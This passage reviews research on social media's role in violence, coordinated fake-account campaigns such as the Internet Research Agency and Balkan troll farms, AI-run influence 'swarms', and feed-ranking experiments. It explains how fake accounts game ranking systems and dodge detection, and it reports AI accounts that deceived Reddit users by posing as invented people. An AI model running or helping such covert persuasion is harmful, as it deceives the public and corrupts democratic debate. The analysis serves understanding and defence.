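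An early version of the paper estimated that there would have been about 13% fewer attacks without the anti-refugee posts. *The New York Times* made a much larger number famous, reporting that attacks were 50% more common where Facebook use was well above average. That number comes from comparing different places, which is the weakest part of the evidence. The 13% estimate is a reasonable guess at the scale of the effect, but it extends a pattern from particular towns and weeks to the whole country, and there were few major outages.

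### Hate crime in Russian cities

*Social Media and Xenophobia* (Bursztyn, Egorov and colleagues, 2019) relies on the same historical accident as the research on VK and protest. Some cities got the network early because they had sent students to university with its founder. The paper compares hate crimes in those cities with hate crimes in cities that had sent students a few years earlier or later.

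On average, VK made little difference to ethnic hate crime. But in the cities where a nationalist party had done best in 2003, before VK existed, 10% more users meant roughly 20% more ethnic hate crimes. There was no effect in the least nationalist cities. The increase was larger for crimes with several attackers, which fits the idea that VK helped violent people find each other. The researchers point out in FREE Policy Briefs that looking for accomplices is risky when an activity is illegal and shameful, and that online groups make the search easier.

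They also tested whether VK changed people's minds. Few people will admit to a stranger that they dislike other ethnic groups, so the researchers gave survey participants a list of statements and asked only how many they agreed with. Half the participants had an extra, xenophobic statement on their list. The difference between the two groups' average counts gives the share who agreed with it, without revealing any individual's answer. Young and less-educated people in cities with more VK users were more likely to hold the view, but no more likely to say so openly.

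The hate-crime estimates and the protest study both rely on a link between students' home towns and VK use. That link weakened when researchers corrected the protest study, so the 20% figure is much less certain than the contrast between nationalist and other cities.

### Soldiers, radio and the rest of the platform

The army carried out the massacres in Myanmar, which is the obvious objection to blaming Facebook for them. One person told BSR, "Facebook isn't the problem; the context is the problem." The UN mission called the army the main perpetrator and found that it also controlled the civilians who took part, because they were equipped and given tasks in the same way across three townships. Soldiers with orders to burn a village don't need social media to persuade them. The army had driven some 200,000 Rohingya into Bangladesh in 1978 and about 250,000 in the early 1990s, before anyone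 in the country was online. When Buddhists and Muslims fought in Rakhine in 2012 and about 140,000 people lost their homes, very few of them had a phone.

The objection is right about who was responsible, but it doesn't show that Facebook played no part. Armies that want to expel a minority benefit from public approval, and the commander-in-chief evidently thought posting was worthwhile. Civilians also looted, burned and killed, and incitement could have influenced them even if it made no difference to the soldiers.

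Older media have also helped incite mass violence. In *Propaganda and Conflict* (2014), David Yanagizawa-Drott compared Rwandan villages that received radio signals with villages where hills blocked them, and estimated that one station's broadcasts accounted for about 10% of participation in the 1994 genocide. Scott Straus, who interviewed convicted killers for *What Is the Relationship between Hate Radio and Violence?* (2007), found that most had joined after officials or neighbours recruited them in person. Radio has no engagement-based ranking, so mass incitement doesn't require it. The station is still blamed for its part in the genocide, but its staff chose what to broadcast, whereas Facebook left that choice to its users, who posted in a language the company could barely read.

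A more important limitation here is that neither the German nor the Russian study can show which part of the platform did the harm. An outage shuts off posts, groups, private messages and ranking together, and a town that got VK early got all of its features. Müller and Schwarz found that the effect grew with the number of interactions between users, which either ranking by engagement or ordinary sharing would produce. The Russian evidence points away from ranking, because the hate crimes in the study happened before VK introduced its algorithmic feed in 2016.

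These objections leave the case about moderation largely intact. Both studies found that a social network can add to violence where many people are already hostile to a minority, and Myanmar was clearly such a place. Removing posts seems to help. From 2018, Germany's NetzDG law threatened large platforms with heavy fines if they didn't quickly delete plainly illegal posts. Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz (2022), in *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate*, found that attacks on refugees then fell in towns with more far-right Facebook users. Facebook could not do anything similar in Myanmar with two Burmese-speaking reviewers.

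Amnesty's claim about ranking remains plausible but untested. To test it, researchers would need to know how many people saw each hateful post because the system recommended it, and how many saw it because they followed its author or a friend shared it. The note about Wirathu's video shows that Facebook could count this for a single post.

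## Coordinated manipulation by organised accounts

The Myanmar army's disguised Facebook pages were an example of coordinated inauthentic behaviour, in which organised accounts conceal who runs them to make a message look more popular or independent than it is. The message itself may be true or harmless. Sophie Zhang, a former Facebook data scientist, told British legislators that Facebook would be right to remove tens of thousands of fake accounts even if all they said was "Cats are adorable" (Joint Committee on the Draft Online Safety Bill, *Consideration of governments draft Online Safety Bill*, 2021). In her experience, most misinformation and hate speech came from real people who believed it.

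### How fake interest attracts real users

Organisers of an operation can create accounts, buy them or take them over from real users. In *I saw millions compromise their Facebook accounts to fuel fake engagement*, Zhang (2021) describes compromised accounts operating "in droves" in Latin America and Asia. The accounts also need an audience, and other subjects sometimes attract one better than politics does. DFRLab's *#TrollTracker* (2018) examined what remained of a suspected Russian network that Facebook removed around the 2018 US midterm elections. The network had put more effort into celebrity groups than earlier Russian operations had, probably to attract followers it could keep when it switched to politics.

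The accounts then react to a post soon after it appears, when the ranking system has little other data about it. If, for example, 200 real users see a post and four reply, the reply rate is 2%. If 20 controlled accounts also view it and reply, the system records 24 replies from 220 viewers, or nearly 11%. The post now looks more than five times as engaging, although real users are no more interested in it. The accounts can also influence who sees it next. If they have spent weeks liking what football fans like, a system that groups users by their past reactions may start showing the post to football fans.

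Early approval influences people as well as software. For *Social Influence Bias* (2013), Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor gave randomly chosen comments on a news site one positive vote as soon as they appeared. The final ratings of those comments were about 25% higher on average than those of comments left alone.

The advantage fades if real users aren't interested. If another 2,000 people see the invented post and 2% of them reply, its recorded reply rate falls to about 3%. So organisers need material that people will pass on without help. They can look for it by trying different messages in several communities and repeating whatever spreads. Using several communities also makes people who are working together appear to have reached the same opinion separately. Once enough real users are sharing a post, organisers no longer need the fake accounts to spread it.

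### Looking for coordination

Investigators look for accounts that behave too much alike to be independent. Suppose 10,000 links are circulating and two accounts each share ten of them at random. On average they'd have 0.01 links in common, so if eight match, somebody is probably running both accounts. But real people don't choose links at random. Fans of the same team share the same news, so investigators pay more attention to obscure links, identical wording and posts that repeatedly appear within seconds of each other. Platforms can also check whether accounts share devices, internet addresses or payment details, which outsiders usually can't see.

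Jeff Allen, another former Facebook data scientist, wrote a program that grouped pages by how closely their posting matched. For *How Facebook and Google fund global misinformation*, Hao (2021) worked with Allen to find groups of pages run from Cambodia and Vietnam that posted in languages used mainly elsewhere. They found more than 2,000 such pages. Facebook called the analysis flawed and said many of the pages had never earned money on the site, but it confirmed that more of the Cambodian pages had joined its payment programmes than Hao had thought.

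Accounts run by real people can look fake. Before the 2019 British election, many accounts posted near-identical messages such as "I support Boris 100%" under Boris Johnson's Facebook posts. Facebook asked Zhang about six times to investigate. The accounts belonged to real Britons who thought it would be funny to pose as bots and alarm their opponents. Genuine campaigners also post the same slogan at the same hour, so a platform that removed every coordinated group would silence some of the people social media was supposed to empower.

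### The Internet Research Agency

The Internet Research Agency (IRA) ran the best-known operation. It was a St Petersburg company owned by Yevgeny Prigozhin, a businessman with close ties to the Kremlin, and its staff posed as Americans. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election* found that the IRA worked at the Kremlin's direction to help Donald Trump and harm Hillary Clinton, and more broadly to turn Americans against each other. The IRA was planning the operation by 2014, when it sent two people to the United States to gather information.

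The US Senate Intelligence Committee counted over 61,500 Facebook posts, 116,000 Instagram posts and 10.4 million tweets by Russia's Internet Research Agency (IRA). Early news coverage concentrated on the IRA's Facebook advertisements, but its free posts mattered much more. The advertisements cost only about $100,000 over two years, while the whole operation cost about $1.25 million a month. The IRA targeted African Americans more than any other group, and one of its Facebook pages, "Blacktivist", drew 11.2 million reactions, comments and other engagements. IRA staff also persuaded some Americans to organise rallies and teach self-defence classes. The IRA's activity rose after the 2016 election, by 59% on Facebook and 238% on Instagram.

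Facebook told Congress in 2017 that posts by Russia's Internet Research Agency had gone directly to 29 million Americans and might have reached 126 million once users shared them, according to The Week's *Facebook now estimates that Russian trolls reached more than half*. The larger number counts anyone who could have seen at least one post in two years, including people who scrolled past it, so it does not measure influence, although many people took it that way. Facebook called the posts a tiny fraction of what was on the site.

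### Did it change votes?

Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) tested for influence directly in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*. The polling company YouGov surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users in April 2016 and again just before the election, then asked afterwards how they had voted. The researchers collected every tweet and retweet posted over eight months by the accounts these people followed, about 1.2 billion in total, and identified those that came from accounts Twitter had linked to foreign governments.

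About 15 people, or 1% of the participants, accounted for 70% of the exposure to Russian accounts. Exposure to ordinary news was much more evenly spread, with the top 1% accounting for 24%. In the last month of the campaign, the average participant's timeline contained about four Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news organisations and 35 from politicians. Most of the Russian posts appeared because someone the participant followed had retweeted them. People who called themselves strong Republicans had about nine times as many Russian posts in their timelines as Democrats or independents did, and most of these Republicans were going to vote for Trump anyway.

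The researchers then compared changes in people's views with how much Russian material had appeared in their timelines. They found no meaningful link with people's opinions on eight issues, with how far apart they thought the candidates were, or with how they voted. Their central estimate was that the exposure moved votes 0.18 percentage points away from Trump, with a range from 1.15 points away to 0.78 points towards him.

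Only about a fifth of American adults used Twitter. If they voted at the same rate as everyone else, the top of that range would mean about 0.16% of voters switching from Clinton to Trump, which would change the margin by about 0.33 points. Clinton needed all three of Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin to win, and she lost Wisconsin by 0.77 points. On these figures, the Twitter campaign probably did not decide the election.

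But exposure to the Russian posts wasn't randomly assigned, so people who saw many of them may have differed from others in ways the surveys didn't measure. The researchers also couldn't tell which posts people saw, or whether Twitter's ranking had moved the Russian ones up. Because so much of the exposure was concentrated among a few strong Republicans, the study provides little evidence about how the posts affected other people. In particular, it is a weak test of whether the IRA discouraged Black Americans, its main target across the platforms, from voting. It also doesn't cover Facebook, Instagram, or the Democratic emails that Russian military intelligence stole and released.

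Christopher Bail and colleagues had also found no substantial effect in a 2020 study of American Twitter users who interacted with IRA accounts. That study covered one month in late 2017, after Twitter had removed many of the accounts.

### Troll farms in search of money

On Twitter, the IRA depended mostly on users' retweets. Facebook's own research provides better evidence that a platform's recommendations can help organised accounts. In October 2019, Allen reported to colleagues on "troll farms", groups in Kosovo and Macedonia that ran about 15,000 Facebook pages with mainly American audiences. Together, the pages reached 140 million Americans a month. About 75% of the people they reached had never followed any of the pages, and Hao reports that Facebook's recommendation system put the posts in their feeds.

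Salon's *Facebook allowed trolls to reach 140 million Americans a month* (2021) reports that the farms ran all 15 of the largest pages aimed at Christian Americans and 10 of the 15 largest aimed at Black Americans. Allen wrote that Facebook had given "the largest voice in the African American community" to people who had probably never met an African American. *I’m convinced* (2021), a blog post that reproduces some of the figures, notes that Walmart had the next largest American audience, with 100 million. This comparison exaggerates the farms' lead because it compares the combined audience of thousands of pages with the audience of one.

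The 75% figure isn't a clean measure of amplification either, because a page's post can also reach people who don't follow it when their friends share it. The published figures don't separate reach through sharing from reach through ranking, or compare either with a chronological feed. Still, if the ranking was bringing readers to the farms, one would expect most of their audience to be people who didn't follow them. The farms also had little reason to write anything original. Hao found that posting one article on several pages could as much as double its clicks.

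Facebook replied that the farms were "financially motivated spammers" and that people shouldn't confuse them with political operations. The farms earned money from advertisements, partly through Facebook's Instant Articles programme. Their motive matters for working out who was responsible, but it made less difference to what users saw. In the Philippines, the clickbait company Twinmark Media switched from celebrity news to praising Rodrigo Duterte during his 2016 presidential campaign. Former employees said they had experimented and found that posts supporting Duterte got the most clicks, though many people assumed that politicians had hired the company. Allen also saw signs that some of the Balkan farms had been in contact with the IRA. Spammers can also sell a page with a large following to anyone.

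### Governments with fake supporters

Zhang's official job was to stop fake likes and followers, most of which had nothing to do with politics. In 2018, about six months after joining Facebook, she noticed that posts by Juan Orlando Hernández, the president of Honduras, were getting large numbers of fake likes, according to Whistleblowers Blog's *Facebook Whistleblower Sophie Zhang Shares Her Story*. In her spare time, she began looking for similar activity elsewhere. Ortutay (2021), in *Facebook whistleblower*, reports that Zhang also found fake accounts used by the government of Azerbaijan, and coordinated political activity in India and Ecuador.

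Zhang told the British committee that Facebook took nine months to start investigating the Honduran network and eleven and a half to remove it, after which it came straight back. She had briefed a vice president, Guy Rosen. By her account, everyone agreed the situation was terrible but nobody thought it urgent. Fake accounts connected to a politician were often harder to get removed than those with no clear owner. She said this was partly because the people who decided how to enforce Facebook's rules were also responsible for good relations with governments.

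Zhang thought the delay had more to do with a lack of outside pressure than with engagement. Facebook acted quickly when somebody could threaten to go to a newspaper, but the government of Azerbaijan had no reason to report its own employees. Critics sometimes suspect that platforms tolerate fake accounts because the accounts inflate engagement, but Zhang doubted this explanation because a few thousand accounts made no difference to a site with more than two billion users.

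This is one person's account of decisions that others made, and Facebook had fired her. But she claimed less about the consequences than many people who quote her. In the memo she wrote on leaving, she judged that "the impact was likely small in each case", according to Gizmodo Australia. The harm she described to the committee was mostly to people's sense of what others think. In an election with several parties, voters may back whichever acceptable candidate looks most popular, and followers are easy to fake. Azerbaijan's network was used to harass the opposition, whose members could no longer tell how many of their fellow citizens really hated them.

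### Language models and "swarms"

The IRA had to pay people to write its posts, but a language model can write similar posts cheaply, in many languages and in a different style for each account. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) warn that the software could also run the campaign. They define a malicious AI swarm as a group of AI-controlled accounts that keep stable identities and memories, pursue a shared goal while varying what they write, adapt as people respond, need little human supervision and can work across platforms.

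Such a swarm would make the usual detection methods less reliable, because accounts that use different words and post at different times don't produce the suspicious matches investigators look for. A swarm could also test thousands of messages and drop those that failed, as Twinmark's employees did by hand. Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to monitor continuously for unusual coordination, but they expect attackers to learn to imitate genuine movements. They think platforms can realistically aim to make manipulation more expensive and easier to discover. They say swarms may damage democracy, depending partly on how platforms rank posts.

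*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which concerns Africa, distinguishes swarms from simple botnets and from sets of invented personas that people still direct. People often use the word "swarm" too loosely, and a large number of AI-written posts is not enough to make one.

By that standard, the operations OpenAI has described this year look like people using a new tool. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, published in June, describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts, probably from China. One wrote comments and made images blaming new data centres for higher electricity bills. OpenAI has a commercial interest in that debate, and many real Americans make the same complaint. In August, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) described an elaborate fake research institute, supposedly based in Israel,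 that seems to have reached relatively small audiences.

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two more cases in October. An Iranian group placed almost 100 articles in the press under the names of invented journalists. A Russian group ran a research centre in Latin America whose local employees apparently did not know who they were working for. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that much of what the centre published was those employees' own research. But the operators also used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents.

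OpenAI rated the Russian operation Category 5, its first rating at that level, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The ratings concern how far an operation's material spreads, not whether it changed anyone's mind. The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports for a superior, and people writing such reports have an incentive to exaggerate their success. OpenAI's reports also cover only people who used its models, so they would not include a group running an open-weight model on its own computers.

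Before the US midterm elections in November 2026, American officials worried that Russia, China and Iran would use AI to plan campaigns against the vote, but *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* (Drozdiak, 2026) found it unclear whether they were doing so. Federal cooperation with states and technology companies had weakened, according to *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026). On 20 October, a fake video linked to Russia accused James Talarico, a Senate candidate in Texas, of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reports that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools then repeated the video's false claims. Chatbots can spread a falsehood to people even if it gets no engagement in a feed.

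From late 2024, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly tested how persuasive AI accounts were on a Reddit forum where people post opinions and award a token to anyone who changes their mind. The accounts wrote more than 1,700 comments, some in the voice of invented people such as a rape survivor. A draft paper reported that they won tokens at three to six times the usual rate. The researchers dropped plans to publish after the forum's moderators exposed the experiment in April 2025. Visitors to that forum have asked to hear the other side, so the result is weak evidence of how such accounts would affect people scrolling through a feed. The accounts also did not work together as a swarm would.

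### Reach and influence

People who think these operations change politics can point to the rallies, the 140 million Americans the troll farms reached, and the harassment in Azerbaijan. Sceptics reply that reach is easy to count but doesn't prove influence. The sceptics have the better evidence on whether these operations win votes in large national elections. The IRA's posts were a small part of what people read, and Eady and colleagues' result agrees with many experiments in which ordinary campaign advertising barely changed votes. Making posts cheaper to write doesn't solve this problem, because a swarm would still be competing with everything else in the feed.

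Many operations have aims other than persuasion. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts estimated in 2017 that the Chinese government fabricates about 448 million social media posts a year. Most of them praise the country or change the subject, and hardly any argue with critics. A survey of people's opinions would not show that distraction kept people from hearing about a protest, or that abuse made a journalist stop writing.

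Alarm about manipulation can also do harm. Eady and colleagues suggest that Russia's campaign may have had its largest effect by convincing Americans that it had worked, which gave them a reason to distrust the election result. For this reason, Schroeder and colleagues expect some operators to welcome being caught. They also warn that people will dismiss real opponents as bots.

The American evidence may not apply to countries with weaker newspapers and courts. Nobody has linked survey answers to what people saw in their feeds in Honduras or Azerbaijan, where fake accounts were used on behalf of the government in power and voters had fewer other ways to find out what their neighbours thought.

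## Field experiments that changed people's feeds

Eady and colleagues could only compare people who happened to have more or less Russian material in their timelines. Researchers who can change feeds avoid that problem by randomly choosing whose to change. Since 2020, four teams have done this with thousands of American users for ten days to six months. All four asked participants how they felt about the other political side, and two found that changing the feed changed those feelings.

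### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

During the 2020 US presidential election, Facebook and outside academics ran experiments on users who had agreed to take part, changing their feeds for three months, until late December. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports that the academics took no money from the company, registered their analysis plans before they had the data, and had final say over the papers' content, and that the company could not block publication. But Meta funded the best-known of the studies and supplied 12 of its authors, according to University College Dublin.

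*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment that gave some people a reverse-chronological feed instead of the ranked one. About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part, according to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023). People with the chronological feed spent much less time on both platforms and reacted to fewer posts. On Facebook they saw about 15% more political content and 69% more content from untrustworthy sources, but only a little over half as much content that software classed as uncivil. Facebook's ranking therefore showed people more uncivil content, as its critics suspected, but apparently less content from untrustworthy sources.

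After three months, the two groups did not differ significantly in affective polarization, issue polarization, or political knowledge.

A second experiment removed reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds. Facebook's data scientists had blamed reshares for much of the misinformation and hostility on the site, and the experiment partly supports them. Content from untrustworthy sources, which averaged 2.6% of Facebook feeds, fell by 30.6%, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*. But political news from all sources fell by more than half. George Washington University's *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023) reports that people clicked and reacted less and knew less about the news. Their polarization did not change significantly. Removing reshares to stop bad information would probably remove much accurate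 information too.

Nyhan and colleagues tested whether people grow more hostile because they mostly hear from their own side. Facebook's software estimated each user's politics on a scale from 0 (left) to 1 (right) and scored pages and groups by the politics of their audiences. For about half of the 23,377 participants, the researchers ranked all posts from friends, pages and groups on the person's own side lower in the feed, including nonpolitical posts. On a typical day, people in the control group saw 267 items, 143 of them from like-minded sources, while people in the treated group saw 255, 92 of them from like-minded sources.

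Sources with no clear leaning replaced more of the like-minded posts than opposing sources did. Opposing sources' share of the feed rose from about 21% to 28%. People also resisted the change a little by reacting to a larger share of the like-minded posts they saw. They spent about as much time on Facebook as before.

The researchers detected no change in any of the eight attitudes they had chosen in advance, which included affective polarization, how extreme people's views were, and belief in false claims. They could rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations on all eight. For affective polarization, the study could have detected a difference as small as about 0.02 standard deviations among its participants.

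These results count against the popular theory that Facebook polarizes Americans by showing them mostly content from people who agree with them. Users were also less isolated from opposing views than many people imagined. Nyhan and colleagues found that, among US adult Facebook users in general, the median user got half of their content from like-minded sources and 15% from opposing ones. About a fifth of users, or tens of millions of people, got more than three-quarters from their own side.

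### Emergency changes in the middle of the test

After the November election, Facebook temporarily changed its ranking to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. The control group still had the ranked feed, so the changes affected what they saw.

Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, objected that Guess and colleagues had not accounted for the emergency changes to Facebook's ranking. In an invented example, 5 in 100 posts in the chronological feed come from untrustworthy sources, compared with 4.5 in the ranked feed normally and 3 during the emergency. A study run during the emergency would find 67% more untrustworthy content in the chronological feed than in the ranked one, while the same study in a normal month would find 11% more. Much of the protection in the first result came from measures that Facebook later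 withdrew, but a reader might attribute it to the company's ordinary ranking.

Courthouse News reported that *Science*, which had published the original paper, printed the objection with an editorial and a reply from the original team. The objection is sound where untrustworthy content is concerned. The comparison is still a fair measure of the feed Facebook ran that autumn, because the researchers assigned people at random. But the 69% figure is not a sound estimate of what Facebook's ranking does in ordinary times.

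The finding on attitudes is less vulnerable, but it could still be affected. The changes came about halfway through the three months, so for up to seven weeks the experiment compared a chronological feed with an unusually restrained ranked one. If Facebook's ordinary ranking does polarize people, this comparison would have made the harm harder to detect.

Anthony Paik, one of the objectors, also concluded from the episode that companies can reduce misinformation by changing their ranking but may have no financial reason to. Michael Wagner, whom the project appointed as an independent observer, described the academics' position as "independence by permission". They controlled the analysis, but the episode showed that Meta could still change the product during the test.

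### Less hostility and more hostility on X

The other three teams worked without the platforms' help. The Meta experiments had changed the order of posts or whose posts people saw. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024, published in *Science* in 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues changed feeds based on the content of the posts.

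The participants installed a browser extension that intercepted X's "For You" feed before it appeared on screen and sent it to the researchers' server. There, a language model checked each political post for eight features, such as hostility toward the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. Posts with at least four of these features counted as hostile. The server then reordered the feed and sent it back, with a delay of about three seconds.

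In July and August 2024, 1,256 people completed one of two parallel ten-day experiments, each with its own control group. Nobody's feed changed for the first three days. In one experiment, with 727 people, the extension then moved hostile posts so far down the treated participants' feeds that they saw 91% fewer of them than the control group did. In the other, with 529 people, it added about 11 hostile posts a day that agreed with each treated participant's politics.

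People who saw less hostility ended up 2.11 degrees warmer toward the other party on the 0 to 100 feeling thermometer (uncertainty range 0.15 to 4.06), and people who saw more ended up 2.48 degrees colder (0.17 to 4.79). Both ranges nearly reach zero, so either result alone would be weak evidence. Together they are much more convincing, because chance would have to explain two effects in opposite directions, both as predicted. Short surveys placed inside the feed gave similar results. Democrats and Republicans responded alike. About three-quarters of participants said they hadn't noticed the extension affecting their experience, so few can have been adjusting their answers to please the researchers.

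Seeing less hostility also made people about 5 points less angry and 4 points less sad on a 100-point scale while they were scrolling, and seeing more had the opposite effect. These differences had disappeared by the final survey. Piccardi and colleagues did not follow people long enough to find out whether the warmer feelings also faded.

The two treatments had effects of about the same size, although one removed nearly all the hostile posts and the other raised the number people saw by only 23%. This could be because, post for post, adding hostile posts affects people more than removing them, or because the extension put the extra posts at random positions in the feed, where people may have been more likely to notice them. The estimates are too imprecise to tell.

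Neither treatment significantly changed how much time people spent on X or how often they liked and reposted. The hostile posts got no more engagement than other political posts, although political posts got more than non-political ones. If that holds generally, X's ranking may promote hostility mainly by promoting politics. Because the control group kept X's ordinary ranked feed, the experiment measures how hostile posts affect readers but doesn't show how many of those posts were there because of the ranking. Milli and colleagues' audit is better evidence of the ranking's role.

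### Switching X's ranking on and off

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested the whole ranking at once. X lets users choose between the ranked "For You" tab and a chronological "Following" tab, so the researchers could pay people to stay on one of them. They recruited active American users through YouGov in July 2023 and randomly assigned each to a tab. Seven weeks later, 4,965 people answered the final survey. About 85% said they had mostly or always kept to their assigned tab.

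Before the experiment, 76% of participants used the ranked feed and 24% used the chronological one, so the researchers could test switching in both directions. They turned ranking on for some chronological-feed users and off for some ranked-feed users. The table compares each of these groups with people who started on the same feed and stayed on it, with differences in percentage points.

| Outcome | Ranking switched on | Ranking switched off |
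|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Gave priority to issues Republicans stress, such as immigration and crime | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Called the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacked a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the differences in the first column are statistically significant, and none in the second is. Switching the ranking on moved people 0.12 standard deviations (range 0.04 to 0.21) in a conservative direction on an index of all the questions about policy and current events. Affective polarization and party loyalty did not change in either case. The sample was too small to compare the parties reliably, but the shift seems to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' opinions hardly changed.

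To see what the ranking promoted, the researchers asked some participants to install an extension that saved the first 100 posts on each tab. Conservative posts made up 14.6% of the chronological feed and 17.1% of the ranked one, while liberal posts rose only from 32% to 33%. The ranking changed the mix of account types more than the political balance. The share of posts from news organisations fell from 26.7% to 11.3%, and posts from political activists and entertainers replaced many of them.

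Switching the ranking off did not have an equal and opposite effect to switching it on. Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference to what people did while the ranking was on. Suppose a user with a chronological feed tries the ranked feed, sees posts by a conservative activist and follows that activist. If the user goes back to the chronological feed, the activist's posts will keep appearing there.

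The data fit this explanation. People who had the ranking switched on followed more conservative activists, but no more liberal accounts or news outlets. At the end of the study, their chronological feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never left the chronological tab. People who switched the ranking off kept following the same kinds of accounts. This evidence is more limited than that for the main results, because only 556 of the people who started on the chronological feed let the researchers see whom they followed. The experiment also didn't separately test whether following the activists changed people's opinions.

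Another possible explanation is that people who were already using the chronological feed react more strongly to ranking than other users do. X's default is the ranked feed, so they had chosen the chronological one. They were slightly older than the others, had more education, and used X more for serious news. Gauthier and colleagues got the same results after adjusting for such differences, but they couldn't adjust for unmeasured traits that could cause a stronger reaction, such as a wish to control one's own feed. If such a trait explains the results, switching the ranking on would change the minority who had avoided it, but might have had little effect on the majority, even when they first joined.

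An experiment could separate the two explanations by randomly assigning new users to a feed when they join and switching some of them later, but only X could easily run it. Until someone does, the study is good evidence that X's ranking in 2023 could move some users' opinions to the right, and suggestive evidence that the effect lasts after they leave the ranked feed.

### Five rankings on three platforms

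The Prosocial Ranking Challenge began as a competition in which researchers submitted designs for better feeds. Judges picked three, and the organisers added two of their own. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested all five on Facebook, X and Reddit for up to six months around the 2024 US election, using a browser extension as Piccardi and colleagues had. They assigned 9,386 people to one of the five rankings or to a control group. The posts in the control group's feeds also went through the researchers' server but came back unchanged, so that every group had the same delay.

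Two of the rankings used software from Jigsaw, a Google unit that also helped to pay for the study, to rate posts and comments for six qualities: reasoning, personal stories, shared interests, compassion, respect and curiosity. Uprank Bridging sorted posts by the average of those ratings. The other version, Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic, also subtracted points for hostility and manipulation:

score = bridging average − ½ × manipulation average − ½ × toxicity average

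The manipulation part covered fearmongering, stereotyping and a combined rating for outrage, scapegoating and alienation. The toxicity part covered insults, threats, attacks on people's identity and general toxicity. In a list of 50 posts, either formula moved the average post by about 15 places.

The competition winners replaced or added posts. Challenging Stereotypes replaced the most political fifth of the feed, mostly with posts that cut across party lines, such as a well-known conservative praising a Democrat. Diverse Approval replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both the average Republican and the average Democrat would value. Of the five, it was the closest to bridging-based ranking, which favours posts valued by people who usually disagree, though it relied on predicted approval. Add News inserted stories from 95 reliable outlets with varied politics.

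The table shows each ranking's effect on affective polarization and reported experience, both in standard deviations, and on minutes a day spent on X. An asterisk marks results significant at the 5% level.

| Ranking | Polarization | Reported experience | Minutes a day on X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | +0.15 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | +0.48* |
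| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | +0.36* |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | −0.51* |
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | +0.19 |
| All five together | −0.027* | −0.038* | +0.32* |

All five estimates show lower polarization, and the combined reduction is barely statistically significant. The average gap between people's warmth toward their own party and toward the other was about 40 degrees. The study estimates that it shrank by about 1.5 degrees, which falls short of the usual standard for significance. People became slightly more trusting of others in general. The rankings had no significant overall effect on well-being, empathy for the other party, support for political violence or, despite Add News, knowledge of the news.

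The experience score combined questions about whether people had recently made a meaningful connection on each platform, learned something useful, or seen something that upset them or seemed bad for the world. It got slightly worse overall, mostly because of two rankings, Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. Stray and colleagues suggest that news can be depressing and that people dislike having their assumptions contradicted. Both rankings also showed people posts from accounts they did not follow.

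Time on X rose by 0.32 minutes a day, while time on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes and time on Reddit by 0.2. The changes were small, but the average participant spent only about three minutes a day on X on a computer, so the rise there was roughly a tenth. Stray and colleagues conclude that a platform can sometimes serve society better without losing business. That seems right for X, but these combined figures should be read cautiously. They almost exactly match the study's separate figures for the two Jigsaw-based rankings alone, and a simple average of the five rankings' effects on X is about 0.13 minutes. The combined figure for X also doesn't show that one of the rankings, Diverse Approval, clearly reduced time there.

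Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic has the best record of the five. It reduced polarization, raised time on X and did not significantly worsen people's experience. But the version that didn't penalise hostility had a similar enough effect on polarization that the difference could be chance, so the study can't show that the penalty helped.

Attrition is a bigger worry. About 17,000 people installed the extension, but many soon removed it and only 3,739 answered the last survey. People left the treated and control groups at similar rates, which makes a biased comparison less likely, but those who stayed may be more tolerant of a changed feed than most users.

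### Why the results differ

The experiments changed feeds in different ways, so their differing results need not contradict each other. In particular, they reduced hostility by very different amounts. Pushing down like-minded sources on Facebook meant people saw about one fewer uncivil post a day. Piccardi and colleagues pushed down an average of 85 hostile political posts per person per day, although heavy users raised that average and the median was 22. The two studies defined hostility differently, but that can't explain such a large gap. The chronological Facebook feed cut incivility substantially but also added political and untrustworthy content, and these effects may have cancelled out. Add News doesn't fit this explanation well, because it reduced polarization without singling out hostile posts.

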